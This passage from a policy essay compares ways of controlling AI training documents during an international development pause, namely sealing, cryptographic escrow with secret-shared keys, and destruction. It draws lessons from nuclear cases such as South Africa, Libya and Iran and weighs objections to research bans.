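| Seal in place | Some against thieves, little against the host government | Good if someone maintains the files | Possible under supervision | Good until someone breaks the seal |
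| Escrow | Some, if the company really deletes its copies | Good if the holders agree to release | Possible, one part at a time | Good, since the contents are fixed |
| Destroy | The most, if no copy survives | Poor | Poor | Poor, since the evidence is gone |

Even destroying all the training documents would not add much delay while skilled people were still available. A violator would have to rely on the public record, which would set it back about two to four months at the current lag. It could also rediscover some of what was missing. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, which is too little for inspectors to detect reliably.

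The delay caused by losing access to private files could grow as veterans left, because newcomers would depend more on the details in them. Newcomers would most need the logs from the largest clusters, but so would a lawful team restarting after twenty years.

Sealing documents in place is the cheapest form of control, and companies might accept it because their secrets would stay in the building. But a seal can only show that somebody has opened the archive; it can't stop anyone from opening it. North Korea removed international inspectors' seals from its nuclear site at Yongbyon in December 2002. The inspectors knew at once, and North Korea tested a bomb less than four years later. A broken seal on a training archive would give even less warning, because people can copy files in hours.

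Safety researchers would lose a lot if governments sealed all training documents. To find out why a model deceives its users, they may need to know what data it was trained on and which behaviour its training rewarded. Records of safety tests and accidents could stay open, apart from passages that explain how to bring out a dangerous ability. Training recipes are harder to sort, because the details that help a researcher find the cause of a fault can also help someone build a stronger model.

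### How an escrow would work

A company would gather its code, logs, trial write-ups and messages into one archive, then calculate a cryptographic hash, a short string that depends on every bit of the archive. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash however large the archive is. Changing even a comma would produce a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different archive with the same hash. Publishing the hash on the first day of the pause would commit the company to the archive's contents without revealing them.

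With a single hash of the whole archive, an inspector could not check one document without opening all of them. The company could instead hash each document separately, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash remained. In an archive of a million documents, the company could prove that a particular memo was there by showing the memo and about 20 other hashes, which take up 640 bytes. It should add random characters to each document before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider could guess the contents of a short memo, hash the guess and see whether it matched.

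A company could leave its most valuable folder out of the archive and still publish a valid hash of the rest, because a hash only reveals changes made after it is computed. Scher suggests a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code, which inspectors could audit later. Companies that started such ledgers well before a pause would find it harder to remove something at the last minute. Inspectors could also pick a training run from the logs and ask the company to repeat part of it using only the files in the archive.

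Next, the company would encrypt the archive. The encrypted version could sit in a dozen countries, which would protect it from fire and neglect, since it is useless without the key. The key is then the only thing the holders have to keep secret, and they can split it using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To let any three of five holders recover a key K, a computer picks two random numbers, a and b, and forms the curve

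f(x) = K + ax + bx²

The five holders receive f(1), f(2), f(3), f(4) and f(5). Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out K. Suppose the key is 7, a is 3 and b is 2. The shares are then 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72, and the first three holders can calculate

K = 3 · f(1) − 3 · f(2) + f(3) = 36 − 63 + 34 = 7

Given any two of the points, a curve through them can start from any value of K. Real systems use a key of up to 78 digits and arithmetic that keeps only remainders, so two shares reveal nothing about the key.

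This arrangement protects against both loss and theft. If each holder independently has a 5 percent chance of losing its share during the pause, the chance that fewer than three shares remain is about 0.1 percent. If a thief has a 10 percent chance of getting each share, the chance of getting three or more is about 0.9 percent, compared with 10 percent if one body held the whole key.

Holders in the same alliance would not act independently. Suppose any three of five shares can open the archive, and two holders belong to an American bloc, two to a Chinese bloc, and one is neutral. Either bloc could then open the archive by winning over the neutral holder. Requiring four shares would prevent this, but it would also let either bloc keep the archive closed even after every safety condition was met. Negotiators would have to decide whether early release or a permanent veto was the greater risk.

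They would also have to agree on when to open the archive. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions they propose, such as a record of success in safety research over several years and an internationally monitored project to continue development. These conditions would also suit an escrow. The holders could encrypt different parts of the archive with different keys and release the safety records first.

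The technical body in the MIRI draft would be a poor place to keep readable files. Article X requires it to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. If it held an American company's readable recipes, it would have to give them to China. Encrypting the archive before depositing it would avoid this, as long as the technical body did not receive enough shares of the key to decrypt it.

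Countries that leave the agreement pose another problem. MIRI explains that a country must give 12 months' notice, during which the others may act to ensure it does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. The holders could use that year to replace the departing country's share by creating five new shares of the same key. Old shares do not combine with new ones, but any three old shares would still open the archive, so at least three of the five holders of the old shares would have to destroy theirs.

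Escrow has the same weakness at the start, because the company could read its files before encrypting them and might have kept a copy. The escrow holders control only their own archive, and once they open it they cannot take back what people have read. Escrow therefore protects a lawful restart quite well, but how much it hinders a breakout depends on whether everyone else deleted their files.

### Why nobody can prove destruction

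An inspector can check that a particular disk no longer contains a file, for example by filling the whole disk with random data and confirming that all of it can be read back. But the file might also be on a laptop, in a forgotten backup or with a foreign intelligence agency that stole it years ago, and a company has no way to prove that no copies remain.

Several nearly certain deletions can still add up to a large doubt. Suppose that 20 independent copies of an archive exist and that inspectors are 99 percent sure that each is gone. The chance that at least one survives is

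1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18 percent

| Independent copies | Chance that one survives, at 99 percent certainty each | Chance that one survives, at 99.9 percent certainty each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 20 | 18 percent | 2 percent |
| 100 | 63 percent | 10 percent |
| 500 | 99 percent | 39 percent |

To bring the risk for 20 copies down to 1 percent, inspectors would have to be about 99.95 percent sure of each and know that there were no others. A 10 percent chance that an undeclared copy also existed would raise the total risk from 18 to 26 percent.

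These figures are the chance that a copy exists somewhere, not that a violator can use it. For example, nobody can use a backup tape that everyone has forgotten. But a government that plans to cheat will make sure its own copy survives, so the average certainty over all copies could be a poor guide to that one.

Nuclear disarmament has the same difficulty. Ritchie accepts that no process can guarantee irreversibility, because a determined state can probably rebuild its weapons if it ignores the time and cost. He therefore distinguishes "adequate" irreversibility from the "total" kind, which nobody can reach. By that standard, deleting most copies of a training archive could be worthwhile if it left fewer parties able to use the archive, even though some copy might remain.

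### What happened to nuclear documents

South Africa is the clearest case of a country that destroyed its weapons records. It built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them after 1990, and shredded the technical documents before President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993. It has not tried to rebuild the bombs, but the shredding may have had little to do with that, since the government no longer wanted nuclear weapons. The country also kept the highly enriched uranium from the bombs, which is much harder to replace than a blueprint. Former employees still had their knowledge, and some threatened to reveal it unless they received more severance pay.

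Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to check South Africa's account of its nuclear weapons programme without the design files, which the government had destroyed. They could do this because the government had kept other records, including the operating history of its enrichment plant, and because former staff answered questions. They found no sign that any of the programme remained. A company that destroyed its AI training recipes might similarly keep records of how much computing each run used, so that inspectors could still account for its chips.

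Libya gave up its documents instead of destroying them. When it abandoned its nuclear programme in December 2003, it had bomb drawings from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The IAEA sealed the papers in January 2004, and an aircraft took them to the United States, where they stayed under the agency's seal. This did not control the supplier's copies, and investigators later found that Khan's network also had weapon designs in electronic form, which are much easier to pass on.

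Some of those electronic files were in Switzerland, where police had seized them from the Tinners, a family of engineers who had worked for Khan. The Swiss government had the files destroyed under IAEA supervision and announced this in May 2008. The following year it admitted that copies of some of them had turned up in the federal prosecutors' archive. Prosecutors copy evidence as part of their work, and the officials who ordered the destruction had missed these copies, which nobody seems to have hidden.

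The destruction also damaged the criminal case against the Tinners. The government and the investigating magistrate then fought over whether to destroy the most sensitive surviving pages. The case ended in 2012 with a plea deal that sent none of the three back to prison. A similar dispute could arise over AI companies' archives, since a court hearing a copyright case might want to preserve files that a treaty required a company to delete.

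Iran stopped most of its work on nuclear weapons in 2003 but kept an archive of plans and reports, which could have shortened a later attempt. In January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about 55,000 pages, along with discs holding roughly as much again. Information from the archive led IAEA inspectors to ask about sites that Iran had never declared, and they found traces of uranium at some of them.

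Iran said the nuclear weapons files that Israel seized in Tehran in 2018 were forgeries. If a trusted body had held a hash of the archive since 2003, anyone with the files could have settled the question in minutes. Iran had no reason to provide a hash, but parties to a training pause could make providing one for their training documents a condition of joining.

### Objections and replies

A ban on publishing or teaching training methods would affect universities and textbook writers as well as AI companies. Safety researchers often use the same methods, so they could need permission to explain their own work. Scher warns that governments could misuse the means of enforcing research limits for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

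*Why a research ban?*, a page on the supporting website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a research ban as unwelcome but necessary. It argues that better algorithms could eventually let people train powerful AI on consumer hardware, and that preventing this would then take much harsher measures. By its guess, making it illegal to publish clever new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people, and police and intelligence agencies would deal with the rest.

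That argument works better for new research than for existing documents. A ban can reduce the effort, money and colleagues that research needs over several years, but one person can leak a document in a single upload. Scher informally guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If each of the 5,000 technical staff at leading companies had something worth leaking, and the law had a 99.9 percent chance of deterring each of them, about five would still leak on average. The chance that nobody did would be 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7 percent.

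Putting only unpublished company files in escrow would need much less censorship, because nothing would have to be removed from libraries. Those files are already trade secrets, and the people who wrote them have usually signed confidentiality agreements. The conflict with free speech would return if a government also forbade former employees to discuss what they remembered. It might well want to do so in the first years, when they would remember the most.

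A second objection is that hiding or destroying documents removes evidence that inspectors need. Scher proposes that inspectors review training code for new methods, since an unfamiliar one could be a sign of illegal research. To recognise a new method, they need to know which methods existed before the pause. If a laboratory had destroyed its notes, its engineers could not prove that a technique dated from 2026, and they could falsely claim that a newer one did. An escrow with a dated hash would answer this objection best, because the company could reveal only the relevant document and prove its age.

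Controls could also reward cheating. A hidden copy would be worth little if every laboratory left its files open, but if all the others destroyed theirs, a laboratory that secretly kept a copy would have the only complete record of frontier training. Its advantage would grow as people elsewhere forgot what they knew. Governments would know this before signing, so each would have a reason to keep a copy in case the others did.

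Escrow reduces the temptation to keep a hidden copy by giving honest parties a way to catch up. If inspectors caught a violator using a hidden archive, three holders could open the official one. This threat is credible only if the response is quick. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hidden copy saves a violator three months. If inspectors need two months to detect the work, the holders need one month to agree, and engineers need two months to get the old software running, the official archive would be usable after five months, two months after the violator had used up its advantage. The holders could shorten this delay by practising with a harmless archive of old software, encrypted in the same way. But opening the real archive would also give more people the means to train a prohibited model, so the holders might reasonably prefer to shut down the violator's chips and leave the archive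 closed.
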